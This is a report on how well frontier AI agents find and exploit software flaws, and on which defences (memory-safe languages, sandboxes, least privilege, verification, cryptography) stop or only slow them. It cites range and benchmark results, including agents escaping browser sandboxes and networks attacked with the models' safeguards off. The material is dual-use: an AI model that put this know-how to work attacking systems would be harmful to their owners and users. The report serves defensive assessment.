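More recent tests suggest that models have also become better at finding flaws. In FrontierCyber, a test by the security company Irregular, models try to discover zero-days in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the challenges labelled easy rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra. On the hard ones it rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". The tasks have concrete security goals, so some of this gain may come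 from better exploitation rather than better discovery. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, which suggests that the labels don't reliably measure how difficult a challenge is for a model.

### A network without a planted route

"The Last Ones" contains a complete route to the goal because its builders planted one. An agent might fail in a real network because no such route exists, or because it is much harder to find. AISI therefore spent five months building Zero Energy, a range based on a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. The range has stronger protections and no planted route. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build it, and NCSC helped review the design.

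AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that neither model failed in any run that it finished, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did not succeed once. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

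*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. Given only a goal, the agents formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had seen nothing like this in its earlier ranges. This behaviour is much stronger evidence of independent problem-solving than following a route from one known weakness to the next.

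An agent that succeeded 78% of the time would still win twelve in a row about one time in twenty, so GPT-6.2 Astra could still fail on this network despite its twelve straight successes. More importantly, all 12 runs took place on the same network. They show that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into Zero Energy, but they are only one example of how it performs against networks of this kind.

A single range can also make the difference between two models look larger than it is. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time it finished. The gap was smaller, though still large, on CyScenarioBench, a collection of tasks that a model must complete from beginning to end. Irregular measured average success rates there of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Zero Energy probably has one or more obstacles that GPT-6 Astra can overcome and GPT-5.6 Sol cannot.

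Results on other new ranges vary more. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports similar results for the two models on three ranges with stronger protections than AISI's earlier ones. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range, so better-protected networks can still stop models that were among the strongest a few months earlier.

Some conditions on Zero Energy made the task easier than attacking a well-run company. AISI tested the models with their safeguards against misuse disabled. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to what the agents did. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections that did not work well with its virtual machines, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The agents only had to obtain one administrator's credential, not steal data or stay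 in the network.

Other conditions probably made the agents' task harder. Zorz reports that the network was small, had no real users and had not accumulated old systems. Users make mistakes that an attacker can exploit, and old systems often have weaknesses that nobody has fixed. The network also had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on, and it is difficult to say whether these would have helped or hindered the agents.

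A network configuration error also let the agents reach protected internal machines without first taking over the outer ones, which AISI had intended as an obstacle. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that an agent can defeat strong protections inside an unwatched network, but weaker evidence that it could have got in from outside.

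## Which protections stop an agent, and which only slow it down?

Protections affect an attack chain in different ways, and a faster, more patient attacker gains a lot against some and almost nothing against others. GPT-6.2 Astra's success in Zero Energy therefore doesn't mean that every protection fails against agents.

The dental wholesaler could have made one step of the attack impossible by removing every connection between its home-working server and the customer database. It could have added a step by requiring a second person to approve large downloads. It could have reduced what the intruders gained from a step by letting each account see only a few records, or exposed them with an alarm for unusual copying. Many protections do more than one of these things.

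| Protection | Main effect on an attack chain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Remove most flaws of one class | Errors of logic, and components in other languages |
| Hardware memory protection | Keeps many memory flaws from becoming exploits | Flaws that have nothing to do with memory |
| Isolation and sandboxes | Add a step and reduce what the previous one gains | Flaws in the sandbox or the system underneath |
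| Least privilege | Reduces what an intruder gains from an account | Everything the account is allowed to do |
| Network segmentation | Removes some routes and adds steps to others | Permitted connections and configuration errors |
| Phishing-resistant login | Removes the theft of login details by deception | Sessions already open, and account recovery |
| Formal verification | Removes departures from a specification | Wrong specifications and false assumptions |
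| Monitoring | Exposes the intruder | Anything nobody notices or acts on |

### Removing whole classes of flaw

Software makers usually fix vulnerabilities one at a time. Somebody finds a flaw, the maker writes a patch, and every customer has to install it, which the wholesaler had failed to do. Secure-by-design engineering tries to keep such flaws from arising.

The best-known statement of the approach is *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with nine partner agencies, including Britain's NCSC. The agencies ask makers to take responsibility for their customers' security, to be open about flaws in their products, and to make security the business of their top executives. They say products should also arrive with the important protections switched on at no extra charge, as cars come with seatbelts. CISA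 calls this "secure by default", and the longer October 2023 edition treats it as a form of secure by design.

The engineering is based on an observation in both editions that a few root causes account for a large set of vulnerabilities. SQL injection is an example. A website asks for a customer's name and puts the answer into a command for its database. If a visitor types part of a command instead of a name, the database may carry it out. Programmers who guard against this separately at every form will eventually miss one. They can instead use parameterised queries, which CISA recommends. These send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. An agent therefore gains nothing by repeating an injection attempt through such a form, even a million times.

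*Categorically Unsafe Software*, by Lord, Cable and Zabierek, explains why CISA asks software makers to eliminate classes of defect such as SQL injection, memory-safety flaws, cross-site scripting (planting code in a web page that other people view) and directory traversal (reaching files outside the folder a program should serve). CISA made the case again in a 2026 review (Zorz, 2026, *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*). Lord and Zabierek have since left the agency to start their own software safety organisation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*). They had helped persuade hundreds of companies to sign a pledge to build safer products, but a pledge is weak evidence that the products have changed.

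CISA and its partners wrote that products built this way "will continue to suffer vulnerabilities". Programmers can rule out SQL injection with a single technique, but they have none that rules out bad decisions about, for example, who should be allowed to approve a refund.

### Friction and barriers

A barrier is a protection that an attacker cannot get past just by spending more time or making more attempts, unless the barrier itself has a flaw. Friction is a protection that works by demanding time, skill or patience. If the wholesaler gives its servers meaningless names, an intruder has to examine each one to find the database. A person might give up after a day of this, while an agent just works through the list. A parameterised query is a barrier, because an attacker gains nothing by persisting.

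Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that protections whose value comes "primarily from friction rather than hard barriers" may become considerably weaker, because language models run at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. They report that Mythos Preview took hours to write exploits that expert testers said would have taken them weeks. This is good evidence that the model saves experts time, though the testers were estimating how long they would have needed.

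It can be hard to tell whether a protection stops an agent or only slows it down. Kernel address space layout randomisation (KASLR) places the core of an operating system at an unpredictable location in memory, so an attacker who can change memory does not know what to change. Carlini and colleagues cite it as an example of a hard barrier, but they also report that Mythos Preview got past it by finding another vulnerability that revealed the location. CISA had already judged the wider family of techniques useful for old code but "insufficient to be viewed as secure-by-design".

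KASLR can reasonably be seen as either a barrier or friction. It is more than friction because persistence alone does not reveal the kernel's location in memory. But its value depends on how rare the vulnerabilities that reveal the location are, and an attacker whose agent finds vulnerabilities easily will more often have one. Many other barriers also work by forcing the attacker to find another flaw, which used to be nearly as good as stopping the attack.

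In Anthropic's tests, Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview to scan the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, several thousand times. The model found many memory flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but it could not build a working exploit for any of them. The researchers credit the kernel's layers of defence for this. The model did build working exploits for an attacker who already had an ordinary account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases, it chained two, three or four vulnerabilities to gain complete control.

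A program already running on a machine can make many more kinds of request to the kernel than a stranger on the internet can, which probably explains much of the difference. The result makes it more important to keep an attacker from getting any account at all, because the limits on an ordinary account may not hold for long. But several thousand failed scans by one model in April 2026 show only that the remote protections were too much for that model with that amount of searching. More capable models have followed, so the failures don't establish that these protections are a barrier.

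A protection can also be missing where it is needed. In FreeBSD, another operating system, Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw that gave anyone on the internet full control of certain servers. The usual mitigations happened not to apply to that code. Carlini and colleagues note that they might have judged the flaw unexploitable from reading the source, and that only trying to exploit it showed otherwise. An organisation that lists its mitigations without testing them can also wrongly conclude that a flaw is unexploitable.

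### Memory-safe languages

A memory-safety flaw lets a program read or change memory it shouldn't, such as the space just beyond the end of a stored name. CISA describes these flaws as the most prevalent type of disclosed software vulnerability. In C and C++, the languages of most operating systems and browsers, programmers are responsible for avoiding them. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, Java and Go, have rules and automatic checks that prevent nearly all of them. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls these languages the "most comprehensive mitigation" for these flaws.

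The best measurements come from Android, Google's operating system for phones. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 for the first time, against an industry norm of about 70%. The number of these flaws had also fallen, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022 (Vander Stoep, *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13*, 2022). Google achieved this mostly by changing the language its programmers used for new code, not by rewriting all of its old code.

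Vander Stoep also compares the density of flaws. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. An estimate based on one flaw is imprecise, but even five or six flaws would put the density at only about a thousandth of the C and C++ figure.

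Some of the gap may have other causes. The C and C++ figure is historical, and people have had much longer to find flaws in that code. Google's Rust programmers may also have done different kinds of work. But neither seems likely to explain a thousandfold difference.

Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks in marked "unsafe" sections, which make up about 4% of Android's Rust code, or about 200,000 lines. If those lines were as prone to memory flaws as C and C++, they would contain about 200 vulnerabilities, but Google had found one. Vander Stoep suggests that most of Rust's checks still apply in the unsafe sections and that reviewers examine them more closely.

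### A flaw in a memory-safe program

Some programs need unsafe sections. A virtual machine monitor, which lets one physical computer run several virtual ones, needs them because it has to work directly with the hardware's memory. Cloud companies rely on these monitors to keep their customers apart. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in the unsafe part of a commercially used monitor written in a memory-safe language. The flaw let a customer's virtual machine write to the host computer's memory.

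An attacker could easily have used this flaw to crash the host. Mythos Preview could not produce a working exploit that did more, though Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw might conceivably form part of a longer chain. The finding is evidence that a memory-safe language does not remove every memory flaw. It is weaker evidence about how hard the remaining flaws are to exploit, since one model could fail on one flaw for many reasons.

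Google's near miss is a clearer example, because its single Rust flaw would have been harmless on phones with Scudo, Android's hardened memory allocator. Scudo surrounds large blocks of memory with areas that no program may touch, so any attempt to write past the end of a block crashes the program. Vander Stoep describes the flaw as non-exploitable under Scudo, with no element of chance. The crash also helped Google find the flaw, although the crash reports did not make the cause obvious at first. Not every Android phone uses Scudo, so Google could not treat the flaw as harmless everywhere.

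Memory-safe programs can also inherit flaws from the components they use. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported on an analysis that found projects in memory-safe languages often depend on memory-unsafe components for tasks such as cryptography. A company that asks its supplier only which language a product is written in therefore can't tell whether the product's components are memory-safe.

Even complete memory safety would leave attackers most of their options. Charrier and colleagues attribute roughly 35% of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 to memory corruption, which leaves nearly 60 with other causes. Many of those were injection flaws or errors in checking who may do what. Parameterised queries and similar techniques can prevent many injection flaws. Design flaws are harder to deal with because the software is doing what its makers intended.

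### Memory protection in hardware

Rewriting decades of C and C++ code would take many years, so engineers have also looked for ways to make the processor catch memory errors in existing code. CISA recommends designs such as CHERI, from the University of Cambridge and its partners. A pointer is normally a number that gives a location in memory. CHERI adds to each pointer the limits of the area it may be used for. The processor blocks any access outside those limits, and a program cannot forge a pointer with wider ones.

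After reviewing the memory-safety flaws reported to Microsoft in 2019, the company's Joly, ElSherei and Amar estimated in *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (2020) that CHERI would have reliably stopped at least two-thirds of them. Few people yet own a computer with a CHERI processor.

Memory tagging uses fewer resources, but its protection is probabilistic. The processor gives each block of memory one of up to 16 tags and checks that the pointer's tag matches. With 16 tags, a stray access has a one in 16 chance of matching, so the processor catches about 94% of them. This is strong protection against an attacker who gets only one try. But if the program restarts after every crash and nobody investigates, an attacker who can make 50 independent tries has a 96% chance of at least one match.

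The same hardware can therefore come close to stopping an attacker in one organisation and only slow the attacker down in another, depending on what happens after the first crash. Agents make this difference larger because they do not tire of trying again.

### Sandboxes, and where the attackers went

Browsers run unchecked code from websites, so they confine it to a sandbox. The sandbox makes a flaw in the browser less useful without removing it, and the attacker has to find another.

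Browsers made up a small share of the zero-days in Google's review of 2025, well down from 2021 and 2022, which suggests that this works. But Charrier and colleagues add that attackers have become better at hiding, so some of the drop may be because fewer zero-days were detected, and it isn't possible to tell how much from the review.

Other figures in the review show attackers moving elsewhere, as one would expect if browsers had become harder to exploit. Operating systems accounted for 39 zero-days in 2025, up from 31 the year before. Each browser sandbox escape that Charrier and colleagues examined exploited a component of a particular operating system or piece of hardware underneath the sandbox, and none would have worked against the sandbox in general.

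Several attacks on phones needed three or more vulnerabilities. This partly explains why the number of mobile zero-days rose from 9 to 15, because a chain of three adds three to the count. A rising count can therefore be a sign of better protection. Some attackers used only one vulnerability and settled for what a single app could access, so the protections limited the harm even where they did not prevent the intrusion.

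Attackers also chose easier products. Business software and equipment accounted for 43 of the 90 zero-days, a record, and about half of those were in security and networking products, such as firewalls, where browser protections are little help. Many of these products had basic faults, such as failing to check user input.

The attackers in that review were mostly skilled, well-funded people, and having to chain many vulnerabilities together may deter agents less than it deterred them. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that chained four vulnerabilities and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

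Memory-safe code and sandboxes work better together. Vander Stoep argues that where flaws are common, attackers can chain them to get past otherwise well-designed defences. Suppose an escape needs three separate flaws. An attacker with a 90% chance of finding each one can escape 73% of the time. If safer code cuts each chance to 10%, the figure falls to 0.1%. Reducing the number of flaws therefore makes every sandbox in the product harder to escape, whether the attacker is a person or an agent.

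### Least privilege and divided networks

Least privilege and network segmentation limit what an intruder gains from each success within an organisation. Segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts the connections between them. CISA describes the aim as designing systems so that compromising one control does not compromise everything.

Whether segmentation stops an intruder depends on which connections remain. If the wholesaler's home-working server cannot reach the part of the network with the database, an intruder on the server must find another machine that can. If the server can send the database even one kind of request, the intruder can look for a flaw in how the database handles it. Most businesses need many such connections, so segmentation tends to remove some routes and lengthen others.

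It also depends on people setting it up correctly, and AISI's setup in Zero Energy was not entirely correct. Configuration errors build up as a company adds machines and makes exceptions. Finding them used to take an intruder days of tedious checking, which agents do well.

Least privilege has a similar weakness, because an account's limits are only as strong as the software that enforces them. Mythos Preview's Linux exploits gave an ordinary account full control of the machine. The permissions enforced on the wholesaler's database server can still protect the records after an intruder takes over a different machine, but they do not help much once the intruder controls the database server.

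However, least privilege has one advantage that does not depend on the attacker's skill. If the home-working server never holds the customer records or a password that opens them, an attacker who takes complete control of that server does not get the records from it.

### Phishing-resistant login

An intruder can get in without a software flaw if an employee hands over a password. Phishing uses fake messages and websites to obtain login details, and language models can write convincing messages to every employee in a company. One-time codes sent by text message help, but an attacker can ask for the code on the same fake page that asks for the password.

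Phishing-resistant login uses a secret that never leaves the employee's phone or a small security key. The device answers each login request with a digital signature tied to the web address that requested it, so a signature made for a fake site is useless at the real one. The employee never types the secret, so even a persuasive message can't trick them into giving it away.

Thomas and Moscicki of Google compared login methods in *How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking* (2019). Codes sent by text message blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones. None of the users who relied solely on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. People who choose security keys are probably more careful than average, so the comparison somewhat overstates how much protection the keys provide.

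A real attack on Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, avoids that problem because every employee had a key. Cloudflare's *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022) reports that at least 76 employees received fake text messages and three entered their passwords on the attackers' page. The attackers still could not log in because they did not have the keys.

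The protection covers only the login. An attacker may persuade a help desk to register a new key, or take over a computer where the employee is already logged in. The website's own code can also have flaws. Carlini and colleagues report several that let an outsider log in without the password or the second factor.

### What a mathematical proof covers

Formal verification can show, within limits, that a program has no remaining errors, while testing can only find some of them. Engineers write a precise specification of what the program should do, then prove mathematically that the code meets the specification for every possible input. A separate program checks each step of the proof.

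The standard example is seL4, a kernel small enough to verify in full. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved in *seL4* (2009) that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C match its specification. The proof ruled out whole classes of error, including writing beyond the end of a block of memory, and the work exposed more than a hundred bugs. The work took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools and methods. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, so nobody could have verified it the same way.

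A small verified kernel can still protect a large system if it keeps the other parts separate. The US military research agency DARPA tried this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. One of the test vehicles was Boeing's uncrewed helicopter, Little Bird. Engineers divided its computer into compartments, used the seL4 kernel to keep them separate, and left much of the software inside them unverified.

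Hartnett's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016) describes the trial. At the start of the project, a team of professional hackers could have taken over the helicopter easily. After the redesign, they had six weeks and more access than a real attacker could expect, including control of the compartment that ran the camera. They could not break out of that compartment or disrupt the flight.

A determined state could spend much longer than six weeks, and the attackers in the trial were people working before agents existed. The trial's result is persuasive mainly because it agrees with the proof. If the kernel meets its specification and the assumptions hold, more time would not have helped the attackers. That makes verified separation a better barrier than the Linux kernel's remote defences, which are trusted because attempts to break them have failed so far.

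Compilers, which translate source code into a form a machine can run, provide a larger test of this difference. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random programs and checked whether compilers translated them correctly. They reported more than 325 bugs across the compilers they tested. Some were in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, but only in its unverified parts. The researchers found none in its verified core after six years of processor time.

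Everything outside the proof remains open to attack. The 2009 seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some 600 lines of low-level code worked correctly. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) removed the need to trust the compiler, but the proof still assumes that the processor works correctly. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two families of processor flaws that let a program work out data it had no permission to read. A proof about software that assumes the processor enforces those permissions does not protect against such flaws.

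The specification can also be wrong. A proof that a payment system follows its rules does not help if the rules let one employee both create and approve a payment. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three verified systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) and found 16 bugs. The bugs were in places such as the specifications, the verification tools, and the unverified code that connected the systems to the outside world, and none was in the protocols that the proofs covered.

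An attacker's agent facing a verified component should look for weaknesses that the proof doesn't cover. The proof still helps the defender, who knows which assumptions it makes and can concentrate checking and monitoring on them.

### When the mathematics weakens

Encryption prevents an intruder who copies records without the key from reading them, but only because breaking it would take so much work. A key with 128-bit strength takes about 2¹²⁸ operations to break. Ten thousand computers, each making a billion attempts a second, would need around a billion billion years.

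Nobody has proved that the encryption in common use is that hard to break. Cryptographers trust a method because many capable people have tried to find a shortcut and failed. This assurance is different in kind from the seL4 proof, and an AI model that is good at mathematics can undermine it directly by finding a shortcut.

HAWK, a digital signature method, was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

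Each bit of strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving the number of bits cuts that work by far more than half. Reducing 128 bits to 64 would cut the time for those ten thousand computers from a billion billion years to about three weeks. The protection would have gone from stopping attackers to only slowing them down, with no change to any computer that used it. Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, so the discovery harmed no users, and reviews are meant to find such weaknesses.

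In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that protect the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but withheld the details and how they found them, so outsiders cannot yet judge how much protection has been lost.

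This differs from the flaws that Mythos Preview found in popular cryptography libraries in April. Those were mistakes in implementing sound methods, and a corrected version of the library removes them. A weakness in the method itself remains even if the code is proven to follow the method, so everyone who uses the method has to replace it.

Replacements exist in the US post-quantum standards. According to Anthropic, the findings do not affect these standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to them by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. The switch protects only what they encrypt afterwards. If an intruder has already copied records encrypted with a weakened method, the owner cannot re-encrypt that copy.

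## How much do protections lower agents' success in tests?

Researchers can measure a protection's effect by giving an agent the same vulnerability twice, once with the protection off and once with it on. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows this comparison, built from 898 vulnerabilities that software makers had already fixed. Of these, 520 were in ordinary programs, such as video and encryption software, 193 were in the Linux kernel, and 185 were in V8, which runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser.

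The agent received the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. It had two hours and one attempt to build an exploit that ran code on a separate target and retrieved a hidden flag. Another AI model checked that the agent had used the intended flaw and not an easier one. The researchers tested seven models, with the developers' safeguards against misuse switched off.

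With the standard protections off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws (17% of the total) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54, and the other four models on 15 or fewer each. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and nobody knows how many, so even a perfect agent might score well below 100%.

### The same flaws with protections on

Wang and colleagues then turned on the standard protections and re-ran each model on only the tasks it had solved without them. All three kinds of target had randomised memory locations. The ordinary programs also had a check for overwritten memory, and ordinary users could not use some kernel features. V8 had its heap sandbox, which confines memory errors to the engine's own data.

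| Target | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 25 of 107 | 10 of 71 | 2 of 38 |
| V8 | 17 of 38 | 3 of 27 | 0 of 15 |
| Linux kernel | 3 of 12 | 8 of 22 | 1 of 1 |
| All targets | 45 of 157 (29%) | 21 of 120 (18%) | 3 of 54 (6%) |

The other four models had 38 successes between them with protections off and none with protections on.

The protections prevented a much larger share of the weaker models' successes than of the stronger models'. Without protections, Mythos Preview had about three times as many successes as GPT-5.4, and with them it had fifteen times as many. A test without protections therefore understates the gap between models on protected software.

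Protections appear to have stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits, but the true share is probably lower. An agent that can exploit a flaw only some of the time may succeed once and then fail on a second attempt under the same conditions. Wang and colleagues gave each model one attempt under each condition, so they could not separate bad luck from the effect of the protections. If Mythos Preview would have repeated two-thirds of its successes under the original conditions, for example, it would have had about 105 the second time, and the protections would have reduced that to 45, a drop of 57%. The re-run also left out every flaw that a model had missed the first time, and the model might have exploited some of those on another try despite the protections.

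The researchers switched on all of a target's protections together, so the results do not show which protection mattered most. The models differed most on V8, where Mythos Preview kept 45% of its exploits and GPT-5.5 kept 11%. GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel, but the numbers there are small.

A program with many known flaws may still be exploited even if its protections stop most exploits. Suppose an attacker's agent can exploit five flaws in a program without protections, and each flaw has a 29% chance of remaining exploitable with them. If those chances are independent, the agent has an 82% chance of exploiting at least one flaw. The chance is lower if the same protection tends to defeat all five.

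Agents also used flaws that nobody had given them. With these included, Mythos Preview ran code on 226 of the unprotected targets, compared with its official score of 157, and GPT-5.5 did so on 210, compared with 120. Usually the agent had found a more useful flaw near the one it was given, but in a few cases it decided that the given flaw was unusable and searched elsewhere. A real attacker could use any flaw that worked, so the official scores understate how many of these targets the agents could take over.

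### Getting out of a browser engine's sandbox

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) recorded how far agents got in exploiting 41 V8 flaws that have since been patched, always with V8's protections on. The agent received the patch for each flaw, which showed it the faulty code. It had up to 300 turns, each with a round of thinking and one action.

Lee and Brumley divided exploitation into 16 capabilities at five levels. An agent first reaches the faulty code, then triggers the flaw, gains some control inside the heap sandbox, and gets access to memory outside it. At the top level, it takes control of the engine and runs code of its choosing. An automatic checker credited each capability only if the exploit worked under three different random conditions, so one lucky guess about the memory layout would not count.

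The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model reached each point at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Got outside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

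Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models. These models gained some control inside the sandbox in 54 cases (each a pairing of one model and one flaw) and got out in only 2. Mythos Preview got out in 21 of 35 cases. In May 2026, the sandbox therefore protected well against the publicly available models, but much less well against Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations.

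Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report that Mythos Preview reached the top level on 21 flaws instead of 18 when they include a second set of three attempts, in which the test software sometimes prompted the model to keep going or to wrap up. No other model reached the top level in either set, though one did so on 2 flaws when run with its developer's own agent software. A week earlier, Lee and Brumley had counted one such success, by GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex.

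Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox in a third of its runs (41 of 123), but it succeeded at least once on just over half of the flaws. The higher figure usually matters more to an attacker, who can install a copy of the browser and let an agent fail many times in private without alerting the eventual victim.

The choice of flaws and test conditions also greatly affects success rates. With V8's protections on, Mythos Preview exploited 17 of 185 V8 flaws (9%) in ExploitGym and 18 of 41 (44%) in ExploitBench. ExploitGym allowed one attempt under each condition and withheld the patch. It also included many crashes found by automated tools, which tend to be harder to turn into exploits than flaws reported by people. Neither percentage is a general measure of how well V8's protections work.

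### Newer models and familiar flaws

Lee and Brumley doubted that more turns would have got the public models out of the sandbox, because the failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. They thought the models lacked the necessary reasoning ability. Later models' scores support that explanation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported ExploitBench scores of 70% for Claude Opus 5, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The scores include partial credit, but a model can score 100% only by reaching the top level on all 41 flaws, which GPT-6 Astra did within five attempts at each.

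OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, says this score may be too high because the model may have seen the flaws in training. In one task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that. Lee and Brumley had found that models mostly used general techniques instead of copying known exploits, but could not rule out memorisation.

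According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI responded by building a version with 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently, between June and August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on them, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% in runs where the turn limit cut it off less often.

Memorisation cannot account for the whole drop from 100% to 39.0%, because other things changed too. The new targets included official releases of Chrome as well as V8 alone, and some of the flaws may not be exploitable under the test's conditions. The two scores may also measure success differently. 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8, which isn't a whole number, so the new score must be an average over several attempts or include partial credit, whereas the 100% score uses the best of five attempts.

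The comparison between the two models is more informative, because both were tested on the same new flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored more than three times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, even using the older model's higher figure. GPT-6 Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits. Its advantage therefore doesn't depend on prior information about the flaws.

### What a time limit hides

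Two hours is a short time to develop an exploit, so Wang and colleagues reran two models on ExploitGym with a six-hour limit, again with protections off. Claude Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 successes within the first half hour. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours and had not clearly levelled off by the end. With these longer runs included, the seven models together exploited 239 of the flaws at least once.

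More time would probably also have raised Mythos Preview's score with protections on, since getting past a protection adds work. The experiment did not test this, and the model might have failed to exploit some of the protected flaws however long it had.

The same model's score can nearly double under different conditions. GPT-5.5 exploited 13% of the flaws in the original study, but in June 2026 TestingCatalog reported that OpenAI had given it a score of 25.95%.

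OpenAI later published ExploitGym scores of 22.0% for Claude Opus 5, 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on both ExploitGym and ExploitBench. OpenAI ran its own models on a revised set of 869 flaws, with a token limit but no time limit, so part of the apparent improvement since May comes from easier conditions.

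These later scores are good evidence that newer models are better at building exploits. But they do not separate results with protections on from results with them off, so they do not show whether standard protections would stop fewer of GPT-6 Astra's exploits than of Mythos Preview's.

### A browser without its outer layers

V8's heap sandbox is separate from the browser's process sandbox, which confines the whole process that handles a web page. Anthropic's best-known exploit test did not include the process sandbox.

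The test used flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. Mozilla fixed them all in the next version. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in 29 other attempts. *Firefox 147*, a summary of Anthropic's system card, gives the number of attempts as 250, which makes the success rates 0.8% for Opus 4.6 and 72.4% for Mythos Preview.

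The difference between the models is far too large to be due to chance. But the 181 successful attempts can't be counted as 181 separate exploitable flaws, because the agent received crashes in 50 categories and could have succeeded repeatedly with the few that were easiest to exploit.

More importantly, the target imitated the Firefox process that handles a web page, but without the process sandbox or the browser's other outer layers. In an ordinary copy of Firefox, the same exploits would have left the attacker inside a confined process. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes ways out of the sandbox that the agent also found, but these assume that the attacker has already taken over the confined process with a separate flaw. An attacker needs both kinds of exploit to take over a user's computer, so the 72.4% rate is not the chance of doing that.

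The same limit applies to some newer results. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra found a zero-day in a common browser's JavaScript engine and built a working exploit for it. But Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, so a complete attack would have required another flaw.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against a complete browser. Experts supervised for safety but gave no technical advice, and the agent could divide the work among up to 64 subagents. After 29 hours, it had built an exploit chain that escaped the sandbox. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the official release. OpenAI told the agent to adapt its exploit to the official release, and the agent succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

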